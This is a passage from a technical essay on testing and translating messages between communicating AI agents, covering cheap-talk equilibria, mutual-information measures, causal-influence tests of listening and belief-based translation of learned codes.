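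This is weak evidence against Aumann, for two reasons. First, the stag hunt paid 5 for joint stag, 3 for hunting hare against a stag hunter, 1 for joint hare and 0 for a lone stag hunter. With those payoffs, stag is the better choice once p exceeds 1/3, so an agent needed much less confidence that the other would hunt stag than in Aumann's game. Second, without messages, two of the four models mostly alternated between actions, which is a poor strategy in all four games. Messages may have helped partly by stopping the alternation, which could happen even if neither agent found the other's stated intention credible.

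A measurement in bits can also mislead in these games. If both hunters say "stag" and hunt stag every time, the mutual information between message and action is zero, because neither ever varies. It is also zero if both always say "stag" and hunt whatever they like. A tester who reports a figure in bits should therefore also report whether the message is self-signalling and self-committing, and how confident the receiver has to be before acting on it.

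### Why agents may say less than the maximum, or more

The figures in the bias table describe the most informative equilibrium, which is rarely the only one. Blume, Lai and Lim (2017), in a survey also called *Strategic Information Transmission*, note that an equilibrium exists for every smaller number of intervals, down to one. With a bias of 0.05, the greenhouse agents could use three intervals, two with a cut at 0.4 (0.97 bits), or a single interval, in which case they babble and convey nothing. Each informative code also has versions that assign the same messages to different intervals, as with the letters in the cup game.

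Crawford and Sobel favoured the equilibrium with the most intervals, because both players expect to do best in it before the sender sees the state. Farrell and Rabin object to babbling because people who share a language start from the usual meaning of a message and ask whether the sender has a reason to lie. If Sally says "my ability is high" and has no reason to lie, ignoring her would be absurd. This argument does not apply to agents that start with meaningless symbols.

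Farrell and Rabin also don't think that people will always say as much as equilibrium allows. In another example, Sally knows which of two tasks is worth doing. If she tells the company, it hires her for that task and her payoff is 2. If the company doesn't know, it does best to hire her as a manager who will choose the task, and her payoff is 3. She reveals the task in one equilibrium, so the calculated maximum is 1 bit. But that equilibrium requires the company to treat every possible remark, including "I won't tell you", as naming one of the tasks. That is ludicrous in English, so she will keep quiet. Two agents with only two symbols cannot say "no comment", so the revealing code is much more plausible for them. The same payoffs can therefore lead to different amounts of talk, depending on what the sender can say in the language.

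People who play the sender in laboratory versions of the Crawford-Sobel game commonly reveal more than the most informative equilibrium allows, a pattern known as overcommunication. The best-known demonstration is a 2006 paper by Hongbin Cai and Joseph Tao-yi Wang. Farrell and Rabin cite a similar result in bargaining, a 1995 experiment in which people who could talk gained more from trade than a well-known theoretical limit permits. They suggest that some people tell the truth despite incentives to lie.

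A figure above the maximum doesn't show that the sender was truthful. Blume and colleagues report that Cai and Wang had considerable success explaining such results with a model in which players reason only a few steps ahead, starting from the literal meaning of the messages. They also describe a model in which lying lowers the sender's payoff, and bigger lies lower it more. If the state has no upper limit, this model has an equilibrium in which every sender exaggerates but each state has its own message, so a receiver who knows this can work out the true state. For example, a sensor that always adds 0.05 to its reading sends a false report in every round but still reveals the exact reading. Language models trained to be honest may behave as if lying lowered their payoff, in which case a maximum calculated for senders who lie whenever it benefits them will be too low for these models.

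Agents that learn by trial and error have no scruples about misleading a receiver. Garrido-Merchán (2026) argues in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that an informative protocol will not survive training unless it is an equilibrium. The closest test is *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, in which Condorelli and Furlan (2023) had two simple learning programs play a version of the Crawford-Sobel game with six equally spaced states. Each program kept a running estimate of what every choice had earned and increasingly picked the one with the highest estimate. They did 1,000 runs at each of 101 levels of bias between 0 and 0.5.

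Most runs ended in an equilibrium. The exceptions clustered around the biases at which full revelation stops being an equilibrium or babbling becomes the only one, and even there neither program could have gained much by changing its strategy. For biases between 0.1 and 0.3, the pairs reached the best or second-best equilibrium. At a bias of 0.12, for example, the best equilibrium separates the lowest state, the next two and the top three, which conveys 1.46 bits. The second best separates the bottom two states from the top four and conveys 0.92 bits. The maximum was thus a fair guide to how much the agents would communicate, though they could fall more than a third short of it and still be in equilibrium.

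The calculation predicted the programs' behavior less accurately at lower biases. With six states spaced 0.2 apart, the smallest lie shifts the receiver's action by 0.2. If the sender's bias is 0.05, that lie would push the action 0.15 past the one the sender prefers, while the truth would leave it only 0.05 short. Full revelation, worth log₂ 6 = 2.58 bits, is therefore an equilibrium for biases up to 0.1. But the programs reached it only when the bias was close to zero, and by a bias of about 0.05 they had dropped to the 1.46-bit code.

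The calculation has to use the states and actions that the agents actually had. These agents conveyed 1.46 bits. The continuous model gives a limit of 1.40 bits for a bias of 0.05, so a tester who used it would find them at 104% of the maximum. With the correct limit for six states, they are at 56%.

Two results show that learning can depart far from equilibrium. When Condorelli and Furlan made high states rarer than low ones, the receiver did worse than if it had ignored every message, while the sender did better. They say they have no convincing explanation. Calvano and colleagues paired a biased learning sender with a receiver that always responds optimally. Their signaling code never stabilized, although both sides earned more than in the best equilibrium.

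In many games, nobody can calculate the limit. Other researchers have used a biased game on a circle with neural networks, but Condorelli and Furlan point out that no description of its equilibria is available. *Algorithmic Cheap Talk* (2023) shows that even approximating the best cheap-talk equilibrium is NP-hard for finite games in general, so probably no method stays fast as the games get bigger. Efficient methods exist for some restricted kinds of game. In a game with six states, a computer can list every way of dividing them into intervals and check which divisions give the sender a reason to deviate.

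### Reporting the score

Condorelli and Furlan report mutual information as a share of the uncertainty about the state, like the percentages for the three soils. This share works well for comparing protocols within one game, but it is little help in judging whether anyone is at fault for a low value. It also does not work for a continuous state, where exact knowledge would take infinitely many bits.

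Dividing what an observer recovers by the calculated maximum is better but can still hide the cause of a low score. For example, two experiments could both use the greenhouse with a bias of 0.05. In the first, the agents use all three intervals, and the observer recognises the top message but can't tell the other two apart. It recovers 1.00 bit out of a possible 1.40, or 71%. In the second, the agents have settled on the two-interval code and the observer reads it perfectly, recovering 0.97 bits, or 69%. The scores are almost the same, but only the first observer could recover more from the messages it sees.

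To separate the two, the tester needs a third quantity, which is how much the protocol itself carries. The tester can calculate it from the log, as the mutual information between messages and states. (If the log is short and the messages are many, chance alone will produce some apparent information. Shuffling the messages and repeating the calculation shows roughly how much.)

| Case | Incentives allow | Protocol carries | Observer recovers | Likely reading |
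|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias 0.05, three intervals | 1.40 bits | 1.40 bits | 1.00 bit | the observer confuses two messages |
| Bias 0.05, two intervals | 1.40 bits | 0.97 bits | 0.97 bits | the agents use a coarser code, which the observer understands |
| Bias 0.30, babbling | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits | there is nothing to understand |
| Bias 0.30, informative | 0 bits | 0.80 bits | 0.80 bits | the sender is unusually candid, training hasn't settled, or the payoffs are wrong |

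The observer's figure divided by the protocol's figure measures intelligibility. The protocol's figure divided by the maximum shows how much the agents communicate as a fraction of what their incentives allow. In the last two rows the maximum is zero, so the second ratio is undefined and the tester should report the number of bits instead.

The last row should be trusted least, because the agents' true payoffs may not be the ones the tester wrote down. For instance, a language model told to maximise its own profit may also put some weight on seeming helpful, which would make its real bias smaller than 0.30. The report should therefore give the payoffs, the list of states and the equilibrium used to calculate the maximum, so that a reader who doubts the bias can redo the calculation with a different value.

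## Testing whether a message changes what the receiver does

The greenhouse sensor's logged messages may carry 1.40 bits of information about the soil even if the agent at the valve ignores all of them. The tester should therefore check that messages change what the receiver does before interpreting them.

Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, divide this check into two parts. An agent shows positive signalling if its messages are statistically linked to what it observes or does. It shows positive listening if the messages it receives change its behaviour. Nearly every pair of agents meets both definitions to some degree, so the tester has to measure how strong the signalling and listening are. Most of the measures Lowe and colleagues found in earlier work covered only signalling.

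### Three measures

Speaker consistency ("speaker" is another word for the sender) is the mutual information between the sender's message m and its own next action a. The formula is the one for messages and states, with a in place of s:

p(a,m) × log [ p(a,m) / (p(a) × p(m)) ].

If one of the two delivery robots announces each door half the time and always goes to the door it announced, its speaker consistency is 1 bit, even if the other robot's radio is broken.

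Speaker consistency suits messages that announce the sender's own plans. The greenhouse sensor never acts, so it has no speaker consistency, however good its reports are. The tester can replace the sender's action in the formula with what the sender observed if the message is a report, or with the action the sender wants the receiver to take if the message is an imperative.

Instantaneous coordination uses the same formula, but a is now the receiver's next action. Lowe and colleagues treat a high value as sufficient evidence of listening, which seems too generous for games where both agents can see the same thing. Suppose that each morning a green lamp comes on over one of the two doors, with equal probability, and both robots go to that door. If the sender also announces the door, instantaneous coordination is 1 bit even if the radio is broken.

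Causal influence of communication avoids this problem because the tester changes the message and nothing else. The calculation has six steps:

1. Set up a situation and fix everything that each agent observes in it.
2. For each possible message m, find the probability p(m) that the sender would send it in this situation.
3. Give m to the receiver, whatever the sender really sent, and find the probability p(a|m) of each action.
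4. Multiply the two to get p(a,m), and add up p(a,m) over all messages to get p(a).
5. Put these numbers into the formula above.
6. Repeat for many situations and average the results.

For example, a sender says "left" or "right" with equal probability, and the receiver goes to the announced door nine times in ten. Each matching pair of message and action then has probability 0.45, each mismatched pair has probability 0.05, and the causal influence is 0.53 bits. If the receiver's radio is broken, the receiver's action probabilities are the same after every message, so every ratio in the formula is 1 and the causal influence is 0.

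The tester can read these probabilities directly from a small neural network. With a language model that returns only text, the tester has to run the same situation many times and count how often the model takes each action.

### Agents that signalled without listening

Lowe and colleagues showed that a signalling measure can be badly misleading. They trained pairs of neural networks on matrix games, in which a table gives each agent's payoff for every combination of actions. In the smallest game, each agent had two actions, and the agents took turns sending one of four symbols before acting. One larger game had four actions and six symbols, and another had eight actions and ten symbols.

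When the payoffs were the same in every round, the agents didn't learn to communicate. In games with some common interest, each agent settled on one action. So the researchers drew new random payoffs for every round and showed both agents the full set. The agents then seemed to communicate. Speaker consistency in the 2×2 game was about 0.2 nats, against 0.001 for random messages. (A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms, and 1 bit is 0.693 nats.) Context independence was also higher than for random messages, and a plot of one pair's choices showed an agent clearly announcing its next action.

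They then trained new pairs with scrambled messages. Each agent received a random symbol in place of the one its partner had sent, so neither agent's messages could affect the other. Two further versions changed how the networks produced messages.

| Speaker consistency, in nats | 2×2 game | 4×4 game | 8×8 game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
| Messages scrambled before delivery | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
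| No training of the message output | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

Scrambling the messages made almost no difference to speaker consistency or to the agents' rewards, which averaged 1.43 with normal messages and 1.42 with scrambled ones in the 2×2 game.

Lowe and colleagues trace the false signal to the design of the networks. Each agent had shared layers that processed the payoffs, then one output for the action and another for the message. To choose well, the shared layers had to separate situations that called for different actions. The message output drew on the same layers, so it tended to produce different symbols for those situations even without training. When actions and messages came from separate networks, most of the link between them disappeared.

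A receiver could still have used this accidental signal, but it would have gained little from doing so. A separate network could predict the sender's action about as well from the payoffs alone as from the payoffs and the message.

Lowe and colleagues also calculated causal influence in 1,000 test games. In 89% of the 2×2 games, it was within 2% of the reported minimum. But that minimum is 1.386, while the formula gives 0 for a receiver that ignores all messages. The reported minima are the natural logarithms of the number of messages, and they are all too high to be values of mutual information, which can't exceed the logarithm of the number of actions.

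| Game | Reported minimum | Highest possible mutual information | Reported average | Average minus minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2×2, four messages | 1.386 (ln 4) | 0.693 (ln 2) | 1.408 | 0.022 |
| 4×4, six messages | 1.792 (ln 6) | 1.386 (ln 4) | 1.797 | 0.005 |
| 8×8, ten messages | 2.303 (ln 10) | 2.079 (ln 8) | 2.303 | 0.000 |

Lowe and colleagues don't explain the offset. It would arise if their program averaged p(a,m) over the messages in step 4 instead of summing it. With M messages, p(a) would then be M times too small and every ratio M times too large, which adds ln M to the result.

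The reader therefore needs to subtract the minimum, which leaves an average influence of 0.022 nats (0.03 bits) in the 2×2 game. "Within 2% of the minimum" then means below 0.028 nats. The conclusion still holds, though a few games could be exceptions. If all the influence came from the other 11% of games, it would average about 0.2 nats in those games, or 30% of the maximum.

### When pooling hides a receiver that listens

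Instantaneous coordination can also fail to detect that a receiver is listening. Suppose the two robots get two equally common kinds of job, and both know which kind they have. A heavy pallet needs both robots at the same door, while two parcels need one robot at each door. The sender picks a door by coin toss, announces it truthfully and goes there. The receiver always goes to the right door for the job.

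| | Sender says "left" | Sender says "right" |
|---|---|---|
| Pallet: receiver goes | left | right |
| Parcels: receiver goes | right | left |

If the tester pools all the rounds, the receiver goes left half the time after "left" and half the time after "right". Each of the four combinations of message and action has probability ¼, exactly what chance would produce, and the mutual information is 0 bits. Within the pallet rounds, only two combinations occur, each half the time:

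2 × ½ × log₂ [ ½ / (½ × ½) ] = 1 bit.

The parcel rounds also give 1 bit. The receiver relies on every message it gets, and the pooled measure finds nothing.

The tester must therefore do the calculation separately for each set of payoffs. If the payoffs are random numbers, as in the games of Lowe and colleagues, no set occurs twice, so the tester cannot divide the log this way. The tester then has to intervene, and include the payoffs among the things held fixed in step 1.

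### Testing effect and content separately

Holding everything fixed creates a different problem if the sender is predictable. In the cup game, once step 1 has fixed which cup the sender sees, only one message is possible, so the causal influence is 0 even for a pair that communicates perfectly.

Bouchacourt and Baroni (2019) describe the general form of this problem in *Miss Tools and Mr Fruit*. Suppose a sender has two messages, u and v, and the receiver always repeats what it hears. If the sender says u 99% of the time, the mutual information is only 0.08 bits, because the formula weights each message by how often the sender uses it.

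Their own measure, message effect, compares the receiver's response to the actual message with its average response to messages drawn with equal probability. For a message m it is the sum, over all responses z, of

p(z|m) × log [ p(z|m) / p̄(z) ],

where p̄(z) is that average. In the cup game this gives the full 1 bit. Equal weights can err in the other direction, since they include symbols that the sender never uses and to which the receiver may react erratically. The tester can prevent this by drawing only symbols that occur in the log.

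Predictable senders may have affected the results of Lowe and colleagues too. In the 2×2 game, the average entropy of the sender's message choice was 1.12 nats out of a possible 1.39, so its messages were still fairly unpredictable. In the 8×8 game it was 0.86 out of 2.30, so the near-zero influence there is weaker evidence that the receiver ignored the messages. The unchanged rewards are better evidence for that game.

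Bouchacourt and Baroni measured message effect in a game where one agent sees a fruit and the other sees two tools. The agents take turns sending one of ten symbols, until one of them ends the game by picking a tool. Both earn a point if it is the better tool for that fruit. A knife is useful for many fruits, so even agents that can't communicate do fairly well.

| Agents with memory of earlier turns | Messages blocked | Messages allowed |
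|---|---|---|
| Games with the right tool | 88.5% | 97.4% |
| Effect of the fruit agent on the tool agent | 0.11 | 3.0 |
| Effect of the tool agent on the fruit agent | 0.06 | 1.8 |
| Games with a clear effect in both directions | 4% | 78% |

The fruit agent had more influence, probably because the tool agent usually made the final choice and so needed the information more.

The absolute values here should also be read with caution. For agents without memory, message effect reached 5.0, although it cannot exceed ln 10, or 2.30, when calculated over ten equally weighted symbols that include the real one. A likely cause is that the researchers drew ten symbols at random for each estimate. Such a draw misses the real message about a third of the time, and the estimate can then become very large. The figures are good for comparing conditions, but a tester with only ten symbols can avoid these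 misses by trying each symbol once.

Bouchacourt and Baroni trained probes to find out what the messages were about. Probes are separate classifiers that predict a hidden fact from the messages. Using whole conversations, the probes correctly predicted the fruit in 37% of games, against 6% for guesses based on how common each fruit was. They correctly predicted the first tool in 31% of games and the second in 24%, against 9% and 8%. They correctly predicted the fruit 37% of the time from the fruit agent's messages alone and 14% of the time from the tool agent's.

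Both tests are needed, because a probe could identify the fruit from messages that the tool agent ignored, and the message effect could be high even if the tool agent reacted to symbols in ways unrelated to fruit. Here both results were positive and the score also rose, which is good evidence of real communication. However, the information the probes found may not be what changed the receiver's choice.

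In the same game, agents with memory did better than agents without it even when the researchers blocked their messages (88.5% against 84.8%), because they had learned to signal by other means. The tool agent might, for example, let the game continue only if its first tool had a round end. Blocking the message channel therefore doesn't always stop communication. When an agent played with a copy of itself, the share of right choices fell to 67%, below the score with no messages. Each agent had its own way of using the symbols, which its partner had learned to read.

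### Separating content from text and attribution in language models

A message can change a language model's behaviour for reasons unrelated to its meaning. The model might respond to any extra text, or to a label saying that the text came from the other player. Lorè and colleagues tried to separate these influences in their four small models. Over whole games, messages had cut the rate at which agents switched actions between rounds from 64% to 19%.

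For the follow-up they took recorded games, stopped before each decision, and gave the model the same history with seven versions of the latest message. They recorded the probability that the model would choose action A. If p and q are these probabilities for two neighbouring rounds, the two choices will differ with probability

p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q.

A model that chooses A with probability 0.9 in both rounds will therefore switch 18% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points each version cut from expected switching, compared with deleting the message.

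| Latest message | Qwen | Falcon | Gemma | Granite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's message | 12.9 | 4.4 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Model's own message, labelled as the partner's | 13.1 | 5.4 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| Partner's message, labelled as the model's own | 4.4 | 1.3 | −0.5 | −2.1 |
| Model's own message, labelled correctly | 4.7 | 1.6 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| Irrelevant text, no partner label | 7.4 | 4.8 | −0.6 | 2.4 |
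| Irrelevant text, labelled as the partner's | −8.2 | −0.5 | −6.4 | −10.9 |

The irrelevant text was a few sentences beginning "The sky is blue." Without a partner label, it steadied Qwen's choices more than half as much as a real message did, and Falcon's just as much. With the partner's label, the same text made every model's choices less steady. The measured effect of a real message on Qwen is therefore about 5.5 points compared with the unlabeled text, 13 compared with no message, and 21 compared with the labeled text.

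Comparing real and irrelevant text under the same label is the best test of whether content matters, and real messages did better in all four models, by 4.9 to 21.1 points. But an irrelevant message from a partner, such as "grass is green", may be odd enough to disrupt a model's behavior, so this comparison probably overstates the effect of real content.

Qwen became just as steady when it received its own message under the partner's name. The two players may usually have written much the same thing, but the result is still no evidence that Qwen used information that only its partner could have given it.

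These tests measure steadiness, which doesn't establish whether a receiver responds to messages, since one that faithfully followed an erratic partner would keep changing its action. A second follow-up comes closer to testing whether a message's content matters. Lorè and colleagues gave the models one of two fixed messages, a promise to pursue "the mutually beneficial outcome" or a declaration that the partner would put its own score first. They also varied what the partner had done in the previous round. Compared with the cooperative message, the selfish one raised Granite's expected switching by 19.9 points after the partner had played A and lowered it by 12.7 points after B. Averaged over the two histories, the difference would be only 3.6 points, so pooling hides responses here, as it did with the pallets and parcels.

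The Granite results also show why testing only the latest message isn't enough. In whole games, messages reduced Granite's switching by 73.5 points, yet in the replays its partner's latest message did no better than no message. The effect must have come from something else, perhaps earlier messages or the fact that Granite had to write messages itself. To find such effects, the tester has to change something and let the game continue.

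Lorè and colleagues had Qwen play the prisoner's dilemma and removed from its internal activity a component that distinguished cooperative from selfish messages. When they did this at the most sensitive layer, Qwen switched in 70% of rounds instead of 6%. They didn't also remove a random component for comparison, so some of the change may come from disrupting Qwen's activity rather than from losing the distinction between messages.

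A test also needs a control in which it should find no effect. In *When Numbers Start Talking*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026) had language models exchange lists of ten numbers with no agreed meaning before playing similar games. The receivers' actions depended measurably on numbers that the models had chosen. When a program inserted random numbers instead, presented in the same way, the actions showed no such dependence in single-round games and only a chance level of it in repeated ones.

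### Why a blank message is a poor control

The simplest intervention is to blank the channel and see whether the score drops. Lowe and colleagues advise against it because neural networks are sensitive to unfamiliar input. An agent that has never received an empty message may fail when it gets one, even if its usual messages contained nothing useful. (They nevertheless formally define positive listening by comparing the response to a message with the response to a string of zeros.) If the agents sometimes stay silent, silence may itself have a meaning, and blanking the channel then sends a false message.

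Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, show that removing a message can reveal little about whether the receiver uses its content. They studied language models that pass each other internal numerical states instead of text. Besides removing a message, they replaced it with one the same sender had produced for a different problem. This keeps the form of the message familiar and changes only its content.

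On a set of school mathematics problems, messages lowered one small model's accuracy by 1 percentage point compared with no message. This small change was the sum of two larger effects. Receiving a message about the wrong problem lowered accuracy by 6.2 points, and having the right content raised it again by 5.2. On a harder set, messages raised accuracy by 15 points, and messages about a different problem still raised it by 8.3, so more than half of the gain didn't depend on what the sender had worked out about the problem at hand.

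Zhang and Emu add a control in which the receiver writes a message to itself using the same amount of computation. If the receiver's own message helps as much as the sender's, the benefit comes from the extra computation and a second agent adds nothing.

### Predicting the response

Swapping one message for another shows that the receiver reacts, but not that it reacts appropriately. To test that, the tester should predict what a particular message will make the receiver do, then send the message and check whether the receiver does it.

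Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019), in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested this in a treasure hunt with four tunnels. One agent could find the treasure but not reach it, and the other could reach it but had to search. In a typical trained pair, when the first agent sent a certain symbol, the treasure was in the rightmost tunnel about 75% of the time. When the researchers took over the channel partway through the game and sent only that symbol, the second agent reached that tunnel after 36 steps on average, compared with 101 when they didn't interfere.

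This test was especially useful because Eccles and colleagues had rewarded receivers during training for changing their behaviour in response to messages. A high causal influence is what such training aims at, so it can't count as independent evidence of understanding. As they point out, most ways of making actions depend on messages don't help with the task. (In mixed-motive games, listening can also leave the receiver open to exploitation.)

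Peters (2025), in *Humanlike Emergent Language in Multi-Agent Systems*, objects that measuring causal influence highlights receivers that follow orders and overlooks those that assess a message and reject it. A robot that can see that the left door is blocked will ignore "go left", so the message has no influence in that situation. The objection is strongest when the tester tries only one situation. If the tester tries many, a robot that rejects only the messages it knows to be bad will be strongly influenced whenever it can't see the doors. But a receiver that never has a reason to act on a message will score zero in every situation, however well it understands the messages, until the tester changes its incentives.

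### A procedure

For agents that the tester can train, the steps below start with the checks that need the fewest resources. With ready-made language models, the tester runs the game with and without a message phase in step 1 and skips the retraining in step 2.

| Step | Fault it detects |
|---|---|
| 1. Train agents from scratch with a channel and without one, and compare their scores. | The channel doesn't help with the task. |
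| 2. Measure the link between messages and what they should be about. Repeat with a shuffled log and with agents trained on scrambled messages. | The link comes from chance or from the design of the network. |
| 3. Fix everything the receiver observes, including payoffs and history, and swap in other messages from the log. | The receiver is reacting to something that both agents can see, or pooling has hidden its reactions. |
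| 4. Repeat step 3 with equal weight for every message in use. | A predictable sender makes the influence look like zero. |
| 5. Swap in irrelevant text, with and without the sender's label. | The receiver reacts to any text, or to the label. |
| 6. Predict the response to a chosen message, then send it. | The receiver reacts in a way that doesn't fit the content. |
| 7. Let the game run on after a swap. | The effect comes later, through the history. |

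Equal scores in step 1 may only mean that habit works as well as messages, so the tester should go on to step 3 in any case.

If the swaps have no effect, the receiver may not be at fault. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) separates three requirements: the format has to preserve the necessary information, the sender has to select and send the relevant evidence, and the receiver has to use it correctly. If the tester can write in the agents' language, sending the receiver a message with the right information in the usual format will help locate the failure. If the receiver acts on this message, the sender's messages were poor. If it acts only when given the same facts in a fuller form, the format is too narrow. If it acts on neither, it either can't use the information or has no reason to.

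## Translating a message by the beliefs or the actions it produces

Once a tester knows that a message changes what the receiver does, the next job is to put it into words. People who build translation systems for human languages can use texts that exist in both, but nobody has such texts for a code that two neural networks made up. Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017), in *Translating Neuralese*, introduced a way round this. They compare what an agent's message and an English phrase do to a receiver, and pair the ones that do the same thing. ("Neuralese" is their name for messages made of raw numbers, 64 per message in their experiments.)

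A message can change what the receiver believes about the sender's situation and how the receiver acts. A translator may be unable to preserve both effects.

### A translation that works by misleading

Andreas and colleagues illustrate the conflict with a game about three shapes. The sender knows which shape is the target, and the receiver must pull a lever marked "large" or "small" to match the target's size. One shape is a large hexagon, another is small and also has many sides, and the third is large and has few sides. One language has a name for each shape, while the other has only the words "few" and "many", for the number of sides.

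The most accurate translation of "hexagon" into the second language is "many", which leaves the receiver with two possible shapes, the hexagon and one other. One is large and the other small, so the receiver has only an even chance of pulling the right lever. Translating "hexagon" as "few" gives the receiver a false belief about the shape, but it makes the receiver pull the correct lever, "large", every time, because the only shape with few sides is large.

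Andreas and colleagues chose to match beliefs because they wanted people to both understand the agents and work with them. The choice is less obvious if "hexagon" is an imperative that means "pull the large lever", since the translation "few" then conveys exactly what the sender meant. The false belief may also be temporary. A receiver that played many rounds through this translator would learn that "few" now goes with both large shapes and start to read it as "large".

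### Scoring a translation by belief

Let s be what the sender observes, c what the receiver observes, and m the message. The receiver's belief about s follows from Bayes' rule:

belief(s | m, c) = p(m|s) × p(s,c) / Σ p(m|s′) × p(s′,c),

where the sum runs over all the states s′ that the sender might be in. To compare a message m with a possible translation m′, the translator calculates the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two beliefs:

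Σ belief(s | m, c) × log [ belief(s | m, c) / belief(s | m′, c) ].

The distance between the beliefs that two messages produce is zero if the beliefs are identical and grows as they differ more. The translation score, q, is the average of this distance over situations, with most weight on those where both messages are likely. The best translation is the phrase with the lowest q.

In the greenhouse with three equally likely soils, the sensor sends A when the soil is dry or salty. After A, the receiver's belief is 50% dry and 50% salty. Suppose human growers who look at the same soils use three phrases.

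| Phrase | Used for dry or salty soil | Used for healthy soil | Belief it gives (dry, salty, healthy) | q, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "checking" | 60% | 60% | 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.41 |
| "needs water" | 35% | 5% | 47%, 47%, 7% | 0.07 |
| "all fine" | 5% | 35% | 11%, 11%, 78% | 1.50 |

A conventional system, which picks the phrase people use most often in the same situations, would translate A as "checking". Matching beliefs gives "needs water", although growers use it much less. Andreas and colleagues prove a general version of this. If several groups of people play with different strategies, and one strategy corresponds exactly to the agents', the score picks that group's phrases however rare they are, provided no two groups share a phrase. (The score doesn't settle whether "needs water" is a report or a request.)

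In practice the translator needs two models of p(m|s), one that imitates the agents and one fitted to transcripts of people playing the same game. It can choose only phrases from those transcripts.

### What a good score guarantees

Agents could still lose some reward when messages are translated by matching beliefs, as in the shapes game. Proposition 1 of Andreas and colleagues limits this loss. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the receiver always takes the best action given its belief, and q is at most D, then expected reward falls by at most √(2D).

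The proof compares a receiver that understands the original message and takes action X with one that hears the translation and takes action Y.

1. Let δ be the most by which the two beliefs can disagree about the probability of anything. Two standard inequalities, Pinsker's and Jensen's, show that δ is on average at most √(D/2).
2. Because rewards lie between 0 and 1, switching from one belief to the other changes the expected reward of any action by at most δ.
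3. Action X is therefore worth at most δ less under the translated belief than under the original one.
4. Under the translated belief, Y is at least as good as X, or the second receiver would have chosen X.
5. Switching back to the original belief can take at most another δ off the value of Y. The total loss is at most 2δ, which averages no more than 2 × √(D/2) = √(2D).

The loss is guaranteed to be at most 0.37 for "needs water" and 0.90 for "checking". For "all fine" the bound is 1.73, which is uninformative because the loss can't exceed 1. If the receiver earns 1 for setting the valve correctly, the actual losses are 0, 0 and 1, because opening the valve is still the better choice after either of the first two phrases. The bound is a loose worst-case limit. It is uninformative once q reaches 0.5, and q must be under 0.005 to guarantee a loss below 0.1.

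The published proof also has a gap. The score averages over situations in which both the message and its translation are likely, but the reward depends on every situation in which the sender uses the original message. Suppose a greenhouse has a cactus bed, where the soil is always dry, and a lettuce bed, where it is dry half the time. Messages are about each bed equally often. The receiver knows which bed a message is about and should water only dry lettuce. The agent uses the same message for dry soil in either bed. Growers say "fine" when cactus soil is dry or lettuce soil is wet, and they mistakenly say it one time in a hundred when lettuce soil is dry.

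If the translator renders the agent's message as "fine", the receiver leaves the dry lettuce unwatered, which is the wrong act in a third of the rounds where the agent sends that message. Yet q is only 0.023, because growers so rarely call dry lettuce "fine" that those rounds get very little weight. The proposition therefore allows a loss of at most 0.21, but the actual loss is 0.33. Weighting the situations by how often the agent sends the original message, regardless of what people say in them, fixes the proof. With those weights, q is 1.54 and the bound is too loose to rule out any loss.

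### The driving game

Andreas and colleagues tested the method on two referential games, one with colours and one with pictures of birds, and on a driving game in which two cars on an 8 × 8 grid must each reach a goal without colliding, though neither driver can see the other car. To collect human messages for the driving game, they paid pairs of online workers to play 382 games on five road layouts, using messages of one to three words. The workers sent more than 2,000 messages, and the researchers set aside 100 of the games for testing.

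In the belief test, an observer gets a translated message and two possible states, and guesses which one the sender was in. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. For messages translated into English, the observer was a simple statistical model of a human listener, which agreed with real people 83% of the time on colours and 77% on both birds and driving.

| Share of correct guesses | Colours | Birds | Driving |
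|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's message, read by an agent | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Agent's message, translated by belief | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Agent's message, translated conventionally | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| Person's message, read by the model human | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Person's message, translated by belief | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Person's message, translated conventionally | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

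Matching beliefs beats the conventional method in every column, but outside the referential games it is only slightly better than chance. An agent that reads another agent's driving message directly scores 0.35 above chance, but the score falls to 0.07 above chance when the message is translated into English. Real people might do even worse, scoring about 0.54 if the model human's disagreements with people are unrelated to whether it is right.

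A second test measured reward. The researchers replayed a human driver's recorded moves and messages while a trained agent drove the other car and received translations of those messages.

| | Reward | Games completed |
|---|---|---|
| Random translation | 1.35 | 64% |
| Conventional translation | 1.49 | 67% |
| Translation by belief | 1.54 | 67% |
| Two agents sharing a language | 1.93 | 71% |

Translation by belief recovers about a third of the difference between random translation and a shared language, but both ends of that range are hard to interpret. A random translation can be worse than silence, because it may send the agent the wrong way, and the experiment had no condition without messages. The replayed person ignored everything the agent sent, so even a perfect translator might not have reached the shared-language score of 1.93.

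This test also covered only translation from English to the agents' language. Overseeing agents requires translation in the other direction, and the driving game's only evidence on that is the figure of 0.57.

### When the sender has interests of its own

All of this assumes that the players share every reward. Andreas and colleagues ran no tests without that assumption, so the problems below come from analysis rather than experiment.

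The bound protects only the receiver's reward. In a mixed-motive game, a small translation error can leave the receiver's reward almost unchanged while removing nearly all of the sender's. In Aumann's stag hunt, Calliope should hunt stag only if she thinks Artemis is more than 87.5% likely to do so. Suppose Artemis's message, properly understood, implies a probability of 88%, but the translation implies 87%. Calliope switches to hare and loses 0.04 points on average. Artemis loses 8.04, mostly because she now usually hunts stag alone.

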